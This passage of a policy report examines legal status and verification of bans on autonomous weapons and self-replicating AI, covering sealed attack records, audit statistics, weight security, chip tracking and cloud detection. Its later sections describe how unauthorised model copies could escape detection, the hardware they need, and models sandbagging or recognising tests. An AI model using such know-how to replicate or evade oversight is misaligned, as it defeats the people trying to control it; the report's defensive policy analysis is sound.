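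A treaty would help either ban become a peremptory norm if it led states outside the treaty to change their behaviour and describe their restraint as a legal duty. A withdrawal clause would not rule this out, since the Convention against Torture has one and the ban on torture is peremptory. The treaty would need members from every region, and their governments would have to say that the ban binds all states.

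Reactions to violations would be especially good evidence. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends a breach by appealing to exceptions. Governments accused of torture usually deny it or call it something else. If governments accused of using autonomous weapons against people began to deny it, or to claim that a soldier had chosen every target, this would suggest a norm was forming. If they advertised the weapons' success and nobody protested, it would suggest the opposite. For now, the United States plans a command to build unmanned systems in large numbers and Russia openly rejects new restrictions, so the evidence is against a peremptory ban.

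### The example of nuclear weapons

In 1996 the International Court of Justice answered the General Assembly's question about whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever legal. It found no comprehensive and universal ban in treaties or custom. The Assembly had been declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal since 1961, but many states had voted against those resolutions or abstained. The court concluded that the resolutions showed deep concern but did not establish that states believed the weapons were illegal. It also saw a tension between the emerging belief in a ban and the continuing practice of nuclear deterrence.

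The opinion also weakens the case for deriving a weapons ban from existing norms. The court called many rules of humanitarian law "intransgressible" but declined to say whether they were peremptory, though the Commission reads the word that way. It also confirmed that the Martens clause still applied and had proved effective in dealing with new military technology. Yet the court left open whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence. Since these rules did not clearly prohibit even a weapon that can destroy a city, they probably do not prohibit every weapon that can choose its own target.

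The nuclear-armed states have held to their position since then. When other countries adopted the nuclear ban treaty in 2017, the United States, Britain and France said they would not accept any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law. They were trying to keep the ban from passing the first step of the test. Military powers could issue the same statement about a treaty on autonomous weapons as soon as it opened for signature.

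Nuclear deterrence had been central to some states' defence for decades by 1996. Armies have had less time to come to depend on autonomous weapons, so state practice might be easier to change. However, the nuclear resolutions declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal, and the recent resolutions on autonomous weapons don't go that far. The General Assembly could also ask the court for an opinion on autonomous weapons, and Russia could not veto the request. A clear answer that some of these weapons always violate peremptory rules would strengthen the case for a peremptory ban more than another resolution would. But if the answer were like the one in 1996, the weapons' defenders could cite it for decades.

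### Self-replicating AI under the same test

The ban on self-replicating AI does not meet the first requirement because states have no treaty on it and hardly any relevant practice. Companies' decisions to stop treating replication as a trigger for safeguards are not state practice, so they do not count against the ban.

Existing peremptory norms would apply only to some uses of a replicating agent. An army that released one to shut down civilian hospitals during a war would probably violate the basic rules of humanitarian law, but the violation would be the attack on the hospitals, whether or not the agent copied itself. A copy that quietly occupies a rented server in peacetime violates none of the eight listed norms.

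Some scholars want to extend the category. Rivera (2025) proposes a "Digital Jus Cogens" that would prohibit certain uses of AI, with autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and the extraction of poorer countries' data as the main concerns. Self-replication is not among them. Supporters of a ban on self-replicating AI might still argue that the danger is serious enough to deserve the highest legal rank. That argument would fit Haque's (2022) theory, in which moral function explains peremptory norms better than non-derogability does, more closely than it fits the Commission's approach. The Commission accepts that the values behind these norms can change and need not be humanitarian, but it says that a norm's importance alone does not establish peremptory status. Governments are likely to follow the Commission on this point because its approach leaves the decision to them.

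There is a good argument for making at least a narrow ban non-derogable. If two governments agreed to let self-replicating agents spread freely across each other's networks, copies might also spread to third countries that had never accepted the risk. Many ordinary agreements affect other countries too, but few could lead to copies of an agent running on those countries' servers.

Peremptory status would make a badly written ban very hard to correct, however, because only another peremptory norm could modify it. States could not revise a technical definition by a two-thirds vote. A rule against AI systems "capable of" replication might prohibit ordinary software for decades. If any part of the ban on self-replicating AI becomes peremptory, it should be a short rule against deliberately releasing self-spreading agents onto other people's computers. The tests and thresholds should stay in a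 treaty.

### What the duty to prevent cross-border harm could do

States already have a customary duty to prevent serious harm to other countries from activities on their territory, and this duty could serve some of the purposes of a replication ban. The classic case involved a privately owned smelter at Trail, in Canada, whose fumes damaged land in the US state of Washington. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered controls on the smelter. The International Court of Justice confirmed in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states.

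Trail is a useful precedent because the polluter was a company, and most AI developers are companies too. If a Canadian laboratory's model escaped and disabled a power station in Finland, Finland could argue that Canada should have required better security. Countries that host copies of the model might also have duties. In 1949 the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible for the damage that mines in its waters did to British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. By analogy, if a government knows that a copy on a local server is attacking foreign computers, it should act to stop the attack.

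The Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm go further. They would require a state to authorise hazardous activities in advance, assess their risks, and notify countries that might be affected. For AI, that would closely resemble a licensing system. But the articles cover only significant harm caused through an activity's physical consequences. A disabled power station might qualify, but a thousand copies of an AI that only use computing time probably wouldn't. Some governments also doubt that a general duty of care applies online. Britain said in 2021 that there was too little state practice to establish a specific customary rule of this kind for cyberspace.

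Like the proposed treaty duty to prevent replication, the customary duty requires only reasonable effort. It does not forbid replication itself. It could give an injured country a legal claim after an escape and put some pressure on governments to regulate laboratories beforehand, but it would not apply to copies until they caused harm.

The duty to prevent environmental harm is not a peremptory norm either. The International Law Commission came closest to treating it as one in 1976, when a draft article described obligations against massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas as essential to the international community. According to the 2022 commentary, the Commission once regarded these obligations as peremptory, but the annex omits them. The comparison would presumably help only if an AI escape threatened harm on a similar scale.

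The verdict on self-replicating AI could begin to change well before any court called the ban peremptory. National laws against releasing self-spreading agents, in countries with different legal systems, would be a start. Governments' responses to a real escape would be stronger evidence. If the injured government protested that another state had broken international law, and that state shut down the copies and accepted responsibility instead of calling the escape a private company's accident, that would be the first substantial piece of state practice. Many more such cases could produce a customary rule. For the rule to become peremptory, governments would also have to say that no agreement between states could authorise the release of such agents, and accept that this applied to their own intelligence agencies.

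## Verifying a ban on autonomous weapons

Whatever its legal rank, a ban on autonomous weapons is unusually hard to verify, because the same drone can be remotely operated or autonomous depending on its software. An inspector could examine the drone's exterior thoroughly without learning whether a human or software will choose its targets.

Inspectors under older treaties could often look for a physical difference between banned and permitted weapons. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron readings, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI systems. A US government commission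 on AI called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for ways to verify it.

A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check than a ban on autonomy alone, since bomb bays and wing mounts are visible from outside. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024) thinks it is too late for that, because around 40 countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon. A ban on autonomy alone would leave those drones in service. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that converting one into an autonomous weapon could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

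The capability test in the Geneva elements of September 2026 makes this problem worse, because inspectors would have to show that the software lacks a capability, which Altmann considers virtually impossible. He would instead require a responsible person to control every attack and have inspectors check afterwards that this happened.

### Declarations, legal reviews and demonstrations

Declarations are the cheapest way to verify a ban. Members could list their armed drones with photographs and dimensions, much as European states already exchange data on their tanks. Gubrud and Altmann propose that members also declare the autonomous weapons they will destroy and the programmes they will end. These declarations would reveal few secrets and give inspectors a list to check. A government could cheat by leaving a weapon out or by declaring an autonomous drone as remotely operated.

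The lists would also miss small producers. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, note that Ukrainian manufacturers build attack drones with Betaflight, a free flight-control program. They add that any motivated group can now make a mobile weapon from open-source designs and shop-bought parts. Chemical weapons inspectors can visit a known list of factories, but inspectors enforcing a ban on autonomous weapons would also have to find weapons built in places like garages.

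National legal reviews show only that a government's own lawyers approved a weapon, and the government could field different software from the version they reviewed. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS encouraged states to exchange review practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy, but did not provide for outside inspectors.

Publishing the reviews would make them more useful but could expose how a weapon works. In September 2026, the delegate of Turkey, a major drone exporter, said for the record that nobody should read the experts' report as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

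A government could also invite observers to watch a drone find a target and hold its fire until an operator gives the command. This would show that the drone can wait for a command, but not that it always does. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only while they lasted. An army could similarly use software that detects a demonstration, or load different software the next day. Demonstrations reveal few secrets because the host decides what the observers see, but that control also makes them weak evidence.

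Gubrud and Altmann put more weight on detecting secret tests. They expect a militarily useful autonomous weapon to need extensive trials in autonomous mode, which would be hard to hide on a large scale. This argument was probably stronger in 2013 than it is now, because developers can do more of the work in simulation and an army at war can test an autonomous mode during what look like ordinary drone operations.

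### Inspecting control stations and software

At a control station, inspectors could compare the number of drones with the number of consoles and trained crews. If a base had 600 drones and 12 consoles, the army would have to explain how its crews control them all. There might be a good explanation, since a crew can launch drones one after another or send them along fixed routes. A cheating army could also install consoles that nobody uses. Armies would dislike revealing how their units are organised and what their operators can see, but they might accept inspections on a few days a year.

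Inspecting the software poses the greatest risk to military secrecy, though it seems the most direct method, because an enemy who obtained the code could learn how to jam or deceive the weapon. Altmann expects armed forces to reject it as far too intrusive. He adds that even if they agreed, inspections would provide little assurance, since the forces could upload a modified version soon after the inspectors left.

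Modern targeting software is also difficult to interpret because much of its behaviour depends on numbers learned during training. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the methods for interpreting these numbers cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. However, inspectors would need to know whether a drone waits for a human command before firing, not how it recognises a tank. Whether it waits may depend on ordinary code, which is much easier to read.

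### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. Their 2013 proposal, which Altmann updated in 2024, avoids the problem of inspecting software by checking attacks instead of weapons. It works in five steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The army keeps this file.
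2. Software computes a hash of the file, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed even one bit. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.
3. A "glass box", a recorder whose design is open to everyone, stores the hash and the time of the command. It also sends them to a second glass box on the weapon, which records when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the codes.
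5. Months later, when the file no longer affects the fighting, the organisation asks for it and computes the hash again. If the two codes match, nobody has altered the file.

The times of the command and the shot also provide evidence. If a drone fired at 14:03:07 and the operator's command came at 14:03:09, the command cannot have caused the shot. If the weapon's box holds the code from the console, the weapon and the console must have been in contact.

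A thief who stole the collected hashes would get only what Gubrud and Altmann call "strings of gibberish", but the times stored with them would reveal how many attacks an army had made and when. The files would reveal more, because a recording of an operator's screen shows how good the sensors are, and that may still be sensitive a year later. Even so, armies would disclose much less than if they had to share source code, and they would hand over only the files that inspectors requested.

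Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armies already record their remote-controlled attacks. That is convincing for a large drone that returns to base, but less so for cheap drones that destroy themselves and their glass boxes. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station just before the attack. Jamming can cut that link, though, so records would be missing most often when a drone finishes an attack alone, which is when inspectors most need them.

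The scheme's greatest weakness is that a hash can reveal only changes made to a file after the hash was computed. An army could let a computer choose the target, generate a false video of an operator, and then hash the video. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and to develop and test the equipment.

An army could also submit genuine records of an operator who approves whatever the computer suggests. To prevent this, Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. Auditors could then look at what was on the screen and how long the operator took to decide.

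A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 illustrates the problem. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that pointed to outdated data in Maven, a targeting system the Pentagon uses. The data still classified the school as a military compound. If a person approved the target based on that data, the strike would have passed a simple check for human approval. A sealed file would at least have shown investigators what that person had relied on.

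### What a random audit can find

Suppose an army makes 5,000 drone attacks in a year, 100 of them (2%) without the required human decision. If its records are accurate, a randomly chosen record has a 98% chance of showing no violation, and 50 such records have about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of all showing none. An audit of 50 records would therefore find at least one violation about 64% of the time, and an audit of 150 would do so about 95% of the time.

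The total number of attacks hardly affects these figures, so 150 records would work about as well for an army that made 50,000 attacks. Rare violations take many more records to catch. If only one attack in a thousand broke the rule, inspectors would need about 3,000 records for the same 95% chance.

The calculation holds only if the violations appear in the records. The table shows the chance of finding at least one violation if the army forges or withholds some of the incriminating files.

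| Violations still visible in the records | Audit of 50 | Audit of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 64% | 95% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

A larger sample does not help if the army never logs the 100 unlawful attacks. Inspectors could read all 4,900 records it did keep and find no violations.

Inspectors would therefore need a separate count of the attacks. They could use the glass boxes on the weapons, which can detect a shot independently, or compare the army's records with its munitions stocks and with public reports of strikes. If those sources showed 5,000 attacks and the army had 4,900 files, it would have to account for the other 100. The treaty should treat an unexplained gap as a violation, since otherwise withholding an incriminating record would be safer than submitting it. But an army that loses hundreds of drones to jamming and gunfire would have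 gaps even if it obeyed the ban, and a cheating army could hide its violations among such gaps.

Forged files are harder to detect than missing ones because they leave no gap. Inspectors could catch them only with evidence that the army had not produced. This is one reason Altmann would let inspectors select attacks on suspicion as well as at random. Good candidates would be attacks in which a drone reacted too fast for a person to have controlled it, or a swarm split into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly control.

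### Investigating after an attack

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, looks for similar signs from outside, in evidence such as sensor data and captured drones. If hundreds of drones change course together in response to events, individual pilots are probably not controlling them. Wreckage can be more conclusive. A drone with no means of receiving commands very likely operated autonomously, while one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. Finding such a chip proves little, because remotely operated drones use them too.

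An army could defeat some of these tests by adding a short delay before firing or fitting a receiver that nobody uses. Kallenborn also notes that military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and that investigators lack the reference copies they have for commercial models. The accused army reveals little unless it agrees to hand over its logs. The accuser may have to reveal more, since publishing sensor data shows how well it can track drones. The wreckage also tends to end up with the accused army's enemy, which has a motive to tamper with it.

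The best-known accusation shows how hard such claims are to verify. A UN report in March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could carry the technology. A sealed record of the attack might have settled the question.

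### Chemical, biological and landmine treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspections of the three. Members must declare their weapons and production facilities and let international inspectors visit them. Members have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed that most were destroyed, according to Scher and colleagues. The convention also covers toxic chemicals with civilian uses, banning them only when someone intends them as weapons.

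Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have worked best at sites that governments declared. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that nobody has conducted one. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had dropped chlorine on Douma in 2018. They reached that finding by examining the attack afterwards, so even the best inspection system had to rely on the kind of evidence that Kallenborn recommends.

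The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a member. Major powers blocked a verification protocol in 2001. In 2026 delegates were still drafting a text on what discussions of verification might cover, according to CBW Events, which reports on the meetings. Developers of autonomous weapons, like developers of biological ones, can work with civilian equipment in ordinary buildings.

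Members of the landmine treaty report the number, type and status of the mines they are eliminating, and must pass laws to punish violations. The treaty has procedures for investigating alleged breaches, but campaigners do much of the checking through a publication called the Landmine Monitor. Gubrud and Altmann describe it as the treaty's de facto verification mechanism and want a similar group for autonomous weapons. Outside monitors can be effective without access to secrets. For example, Human Rights Watch reported Ukraine's use of new mines while Ukraine was still a member of the treaty.

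Some landmines, like weapons that software can switch to autonomous mode, are legal or illegal depending on how they are set up. The landmine treaty bans mines that explode when a person approaches or touches them, but allows mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. A Claymore, a mine that fires steel balls in one direction, is therefore legal when a soldier fires it by command but illegal when a tripwire sets it off. States accepted this distinction even though an army could convert a legal Claymore in minutes. The landmine ban is easier to monitor than a ban on autonomous weapons would be, however, because a witness can see and photograph a tripwire.

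### Whether a ban needs strong verification

Supporters of a ban can argue that inspections are desirable but not essential. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers, none of which has compliance measures. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), produced with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, uses such treaties to argue that clear prohibitions create a strong stigma, which can influence even states that never join. It adds that the laser ban did not stop doctors from using lasers in eye surgery, or armies from using them against equipment. The study says verification could help prevent violations but does not cover the details.

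Sceptics reply that those bans were easy to keep because the weapons were not very valuable. No army expects to lose a war for lack of blinding lasers, but several expect autonomous drones to matter a great deal. Human Rights Watch itself acknowledges that blinding lasers are a much narrower class of weapon. Altmann, who supports a ban, shares the sceptics' concern about cheating. He argues that if one member could secretly keep the weapons and attack another that had complied, even members that meant to comply would have a reason to keep some.

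Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States have often been willing to do without it, but this count does not show whether they kept those agreements less faithfully. The same survey found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. A ban with strong inspections would require something governments have rarely agreed to this century.

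Verification also matters politically. The US needs a two-thirds Senate vote to ratify a treaty, and doubts about verification were a major issue when the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Altmann says that governments have sometimes used such doubts as a pretext for opposing arms control. A tested system of sealed records would make that pretext harder to use. States could start before any treaty exists by giving hashes of their records to a trusted intermediary, then releasing the records when someone disputes an attack.

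Gubrud and Altmann argued in a later post, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, that records, routine inspections and national intelligence would together deter cheating, because the military benefits were "uncertain and hypothetical". The Pentagon's plans show that armies no longer see the benefits that way. Gubrud and Altmann's 2013 paper was more careful, judging the proposed measures sufficient for a ban on weapons designed to attack people and non-strategic military targets, but saying that weapons of strategic concern might need stronger measures.

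That distinction is a good basis for deciding how much verification to demand. An army that hunted infantry with autonomous drones would have to do it repeatedly to gain much, and each attack would leave wreckage and witnesses. A ban on targeting people could therefore begin with reporting, sealed records and outside monitors. An army that secretly prepared a swarm to destroy a rival's air defences might need to cheat only once, and an audit several months later would not help the rival.

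## Verifying a ban on self-replicating AI

An unauthorised copy of an AI system is the same software, running on the same kind of machine, as an authorised one, and differs only in lacking permission. Inspectors would therefore have to find the running copies and compare them with a record of permissions. A treaty can create that record by making operators register which models they run, on which machines and until when. Finding the copies is much harder, because researchers designed most of the methods proposed for AI agreements to detect something far larger.

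### Methods designed for large training runs

Training an advanced model ties up thousands of specialised chips for months, and only a few companies can make the chips, so governments have something expensive and bulky to count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the think tank RAND, sorts the options into six layers, each of which might eventually verify an agreement by itself:

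- features inside the chips that log their activity
- network taps that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence activities

The technical layers support "compute accounting". A data centre declares every job its chips ran, and a verifier reruns a sample to check the declarations. If the declared jobs account for all the chips' capacity, none was left for a secret training run.

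This accounting can miss small jobs. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and its sensors measure computing to within 1%, the error could hide 100 chips, enough for a dozen eight-chip servers. The RAND paper limits its claims to work that uses thousands of chips for months. It suggests that on-chip features and network taps might still reveal a small deployment of an advanced model, because they expose the code and data. Sensors would probably miss it, and so would staff-based methods, since very few people need to take part.

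Many of the technical methods are also years away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how much work each method would take. Two later reviews, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), add their own estimates. The table lists these estimates alongside what each method could do about an unauthorised copy.

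| Method | Time needed | Source of estimate | Value against an unauthorised copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Available now | Ansari | Show where chips are, but not which models they usually run |
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Available now | Ansari | Can show unexplained use, if someone looks |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Under a year | Scher and Thiergart | Useful only if people know about the copy |
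| Customer identity checks | About a year | Avellar and Grunewald | Catch some rentals, but not break-ins |
| Locating chips by signal delay | About a year | Avellar and Grunewald | Finds smuggled chips, not copies |
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | 1–4 years | Scher and Thiergart | Stops a developer from swapping models after a test |
| Keeping weights in a few guarded data centres | 1–5 years | Scher and Thiergart | Strong for secret weights, useless for published ones |
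| Chips that run only approved models | 2–6 years | Scher and Thiergart | Blocks copies, but only on chips with the feature |
| Meters inside chips that count operations | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 more to spread | Ansari | Very little, since a copy needs few operations |

The technologies needed to verify a ban will take years to develop, whenever the work starts. In April 2026, Ansari still listed on-chip meters among the technologies without working prototypes.

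### How little hardware a copy needs

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The main requirement is enough memory for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with about 1.05 trillion weights needs about 1,050 GB at one byte each. Kimi K2, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, is close to this size. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 GB of memory, has 1,128 GB, which is enough to hold the weights and leave 78 GB for working memory.

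| Parameters | Bytes for each | Size of weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion | 1 | 1,050 GB | One server with eight 141 GB chips |
| 1.05 trillion | 0.5 | 525 GB | Four of the same chips |
| 27 billion | 0.5 | 13.5 GB | One 24 GB graphics card |
| 8 billion | 0.5 | 4 GB | A laptop |

Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces accuracy somewhat but halves the memory needed. The 27-billion-parameter row matches Qwen3.6-27B, the model that spread through four countries in the 2026 experiment.

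A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) put the minimum higher, at eight to sixteen chips for the most advanced systems and 72 or more for some designs. Even 72 chips are far fewer than anyone can detect from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can spot most unconcealed sites with the power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips by their cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. By the same figures, an eight-chip server would draw about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes clusters smaller than eight H100s as "effectively undetectable".

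An H200 computes about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, so the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would count the eight-chip server as about eight H100s. Monitoring would start at 16. A replication treaty would do better to count memory than speed. That would still help only with the largest models, because smaller ones can run on consumer hardware, which Scher and Thiergart think it is probably infeasible to bring under any authority.

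Chip tracking also assumes that a violator needs its own chips. That is reasonable for a government that wants to train a model in secret, but a replicating agent can use someone else's. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think owners could be found for much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Inspectors enforcing a training treaty would worry mainly about that million, but under a replication ban they would have to worry about the 15.7 million as well, since a copy could break into any server that its owner had left exposed.

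### Inspectors and chips that report on themselves

Inspectors can already visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with export records, which Avellar and Grunewald recommend for high-risk exports of American chips. They also describe a 2026 case in which US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the scheme involved dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Inspectors can detect dummy servers by checking that the machines work. They would find it harder to detect an unauthorised AI copy that had run on a real server until an hour before they arrived.

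Chips that record what they run could fill that gap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure hardware that issues receipts for a chip's work, including evidence of which model it ran. A stricter design would stop a chip from running any model without approval. Scher favours a list of approved models over a list of forbidden ones, because testers can rarely rule out a forbidden ability in an unlisted model. A list of approved models would also suit a replication ban better, because changing a few weights produces a new file that would not be on a list of forbidden files. The approval would also have to specify which machine the model may run on, or an approved model could copy itself freely.

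Of the proposed methods, this one comes closest to enforcing the ban directly, and it requires the most from governments. Someone would have to decide which models the world's AI chips may run, and states would reasonably fear that a rival could use the same mechanism against them. Millions of existing chips lack the feature. The closest precedent Scher finds is copy protection on digital media, which has a poor record.

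### Keeping secret weights inside the data centre

If a company has kept its model's weights secret, inspectors can make sure the weights don't leave the sites where they are stored, instead of searching the world for copies. Scher and Thiergart consider this the most promising way to know where every copy of a model is running. The weights would stay in one or a few data centres, under security strong enough to stop the developer's staff and the host government from removing them.

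A larger model takes longer to copy out over a network, which gives a security team more time to notice. At one gigabit a second, copying out a 1,050 GB model takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the data that can enter and leave a group of chips, so that the chips can answer users in text but cannot join a training run spread over several sites. The same limit would slow an escape. At one megabyte a second, the 1,050 GB model would need about 12 days to get out, but a 4 GB model would need little more than an hour.

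*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also focuses on the link between a data centre and the outside world, and mentions international red lines as a possible use. Fingerprinting all the traffic would make it hard for an operator to deny a large transfer afterwards. A more speculative idea from Scher and Thiergart is to run a small but essential part of the model, such as one layer, only in a monitored data centre. Every copy would then need a connection to that data centre to work, and inspectors could stop them all by cutting it off. The idea fails if anyone can reconstruct the missing part.

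Inspectors could check most of these precautions without finding a copy, which is a strong practical argument for writing the ban as a duty to prevent replication. A government cannot show that no copy is running anywhere on its territory, but it can show that its companies limit outgoing traffic and guard their weights. Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state, however, so records of compliance should offer only limited reassurance.

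### Weights that are already public

Monitoring the data that leaves AI developers' servers would not help verify the ban for models that anyone can download. If an inspector found Qwen3.6-27B running on a server in Lisbon, the file would be identical whether the owner, an intruder, or another copy of the model had installed it. The inspector would have to ask the owner and examine the server's login records, which an intruder may have altered.

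Nobody knows how many such copies exist. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 collections of model files on the sharing site Hugging Face in which the publishers had modified the models' safety training. The collections had 43.1 million downloads in total, and the modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals. Downloads overstate the number of people who run a model, because one person or program may download the same file many times. No treaty can recall files that have already been downloaded, but hosting sites could remove the weights, which would make them somewhat harder for an agent to get.

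A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that models running on consumer hardware worth less than $5,000 are "really not that smart". This is somewhat reassuring about a 4 GB model on a laptop, but less so about Qwen3.6-27B, which has already broken into deliberately vulnerable servers. Air and colleagues expect each generation of models to bring self-replication closer to cheap hardware, where containment would be much harder, although the most capable models still need far more hardware.

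A treaty should not commit governments to verifying that no unauthorised copies of existing open models are running. It could require tests before a company publishes new weights. For models already released, governments would have to rely on noticing what copies do, such as breaking into a server or renting one under a false name.

### What a test before release can prove

Foreign inspectors could already watch a developer test a model. Scher and Thiergart divide the task into testing the right model, protecting both sides' secrets and making the test effective. Better hardware might eventually solve the first two problems, but it would not make the test effective.

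A test can show that a model is able to copy itself, but not that it is unable to. A model may fail because the testers gave it a poor scaffold or too few attempts. Even a hundred failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and an escaped system could try thousands of times. Somebody might also give the model the ability by training it further after the test.

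The model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call "sandbagging". Scher and Thiergart warn that this may be impossible to rule out in sufficiently advanced systems. Scher adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that the field lacks tests that are robust to this. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but a model could learn to behave differently under test without any engineer intending it, so an honest developer might unknowingly submit a misleading result.

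Current tests do not reliably measure whether a model would copy itself without being asked. The safest use of these tests is to decide when to add precautions. A model that replicates in the test would need tighter security and perhaps could not be published, while one that does not replicate would still need the basic protections required of every advanced system.

### What cloud providers can see

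Cloud companies are better placed than inspectors to notice an unauthorised copy because they own many of the machines suitable for running one. They already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work takes, for billing and fraud detection. Ansari reports that software can use these records to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when customers cooperate. An unauthorised copy may be harder to identify, because it mostly answers prompts and issues commands, as the authorised models on neighbouring servers do.

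The usual warning thresholds would not help either. In one proposal that Ansari describes, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a regulatory limit. A training run on 5,000 chips for 90 days uses 10.8 million chip-hours. A copy running on eight chips uses 5,760 in a month, about one two-thousandth as much, and a small model on one chip uses 720. A limit low enough to catch such copies would also flag a great many ordinary businesses.

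Identity checks are more useful against an agent that tries to rent a server by itself. A provider could ask who owns the account, who controls the company behind it and what the computing is for. An agent might answer with forged documents or hire a person to open the account. An applicant rejected by one provider can also try another, so the checks work poorly unless many providers share information about suspicious applications.

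Identity checks would not catch a copy that breaks into an existing customer's server, since the account holder is genuine. Some cryptocurrency miners steal computing time in much the same way, and Scher notes that cloud providers already offer tools to detect them. A similar tool could search for well-known weight files on servers whose owners never installed them. It would miss altered files. Many customers would also object to a provider searching their disks, but they could run the tool themselves.

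### Who would notice a copy, and how soon

Nobody has measured how well a self-replicating AI can be detected, because as of June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of an AI system operating outside human control on which to test their detection methods. The best guide to whether a copy would be found is where it runs. On a company's server, the security team might find it, and if that took as long as finding a typical intrusion, the copy would have about ten days. On a rented server, the first sign might be an unpaid bill. On a private machine whose owner wants the copy there, almost no traces are visible from outside.

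One expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* recommended monitoring traffic to the companies that run advanced models, and called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". It should work well against an agent that uses a company's model over the internet, but such an agent falls outside the definition of self-replication. A true replica has its own weights and need not contact any of those companies, so monitoring this traffic may not detect it.

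In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale (2026) tested a program that looks for AI agents that employees have installed without permission. Two simpler sets of rules, based only on behaviour, raised a false alarm for every ordinary program built to act like an agent. Canale's program raised no false alarms for these programs and detected all 12 artificial agents in most runs, partly by checking whether they contacted a known AI service. The test covered only one workstation, and a self-replicating AI that runs its own model might not contact such a service, so this check could miss it.

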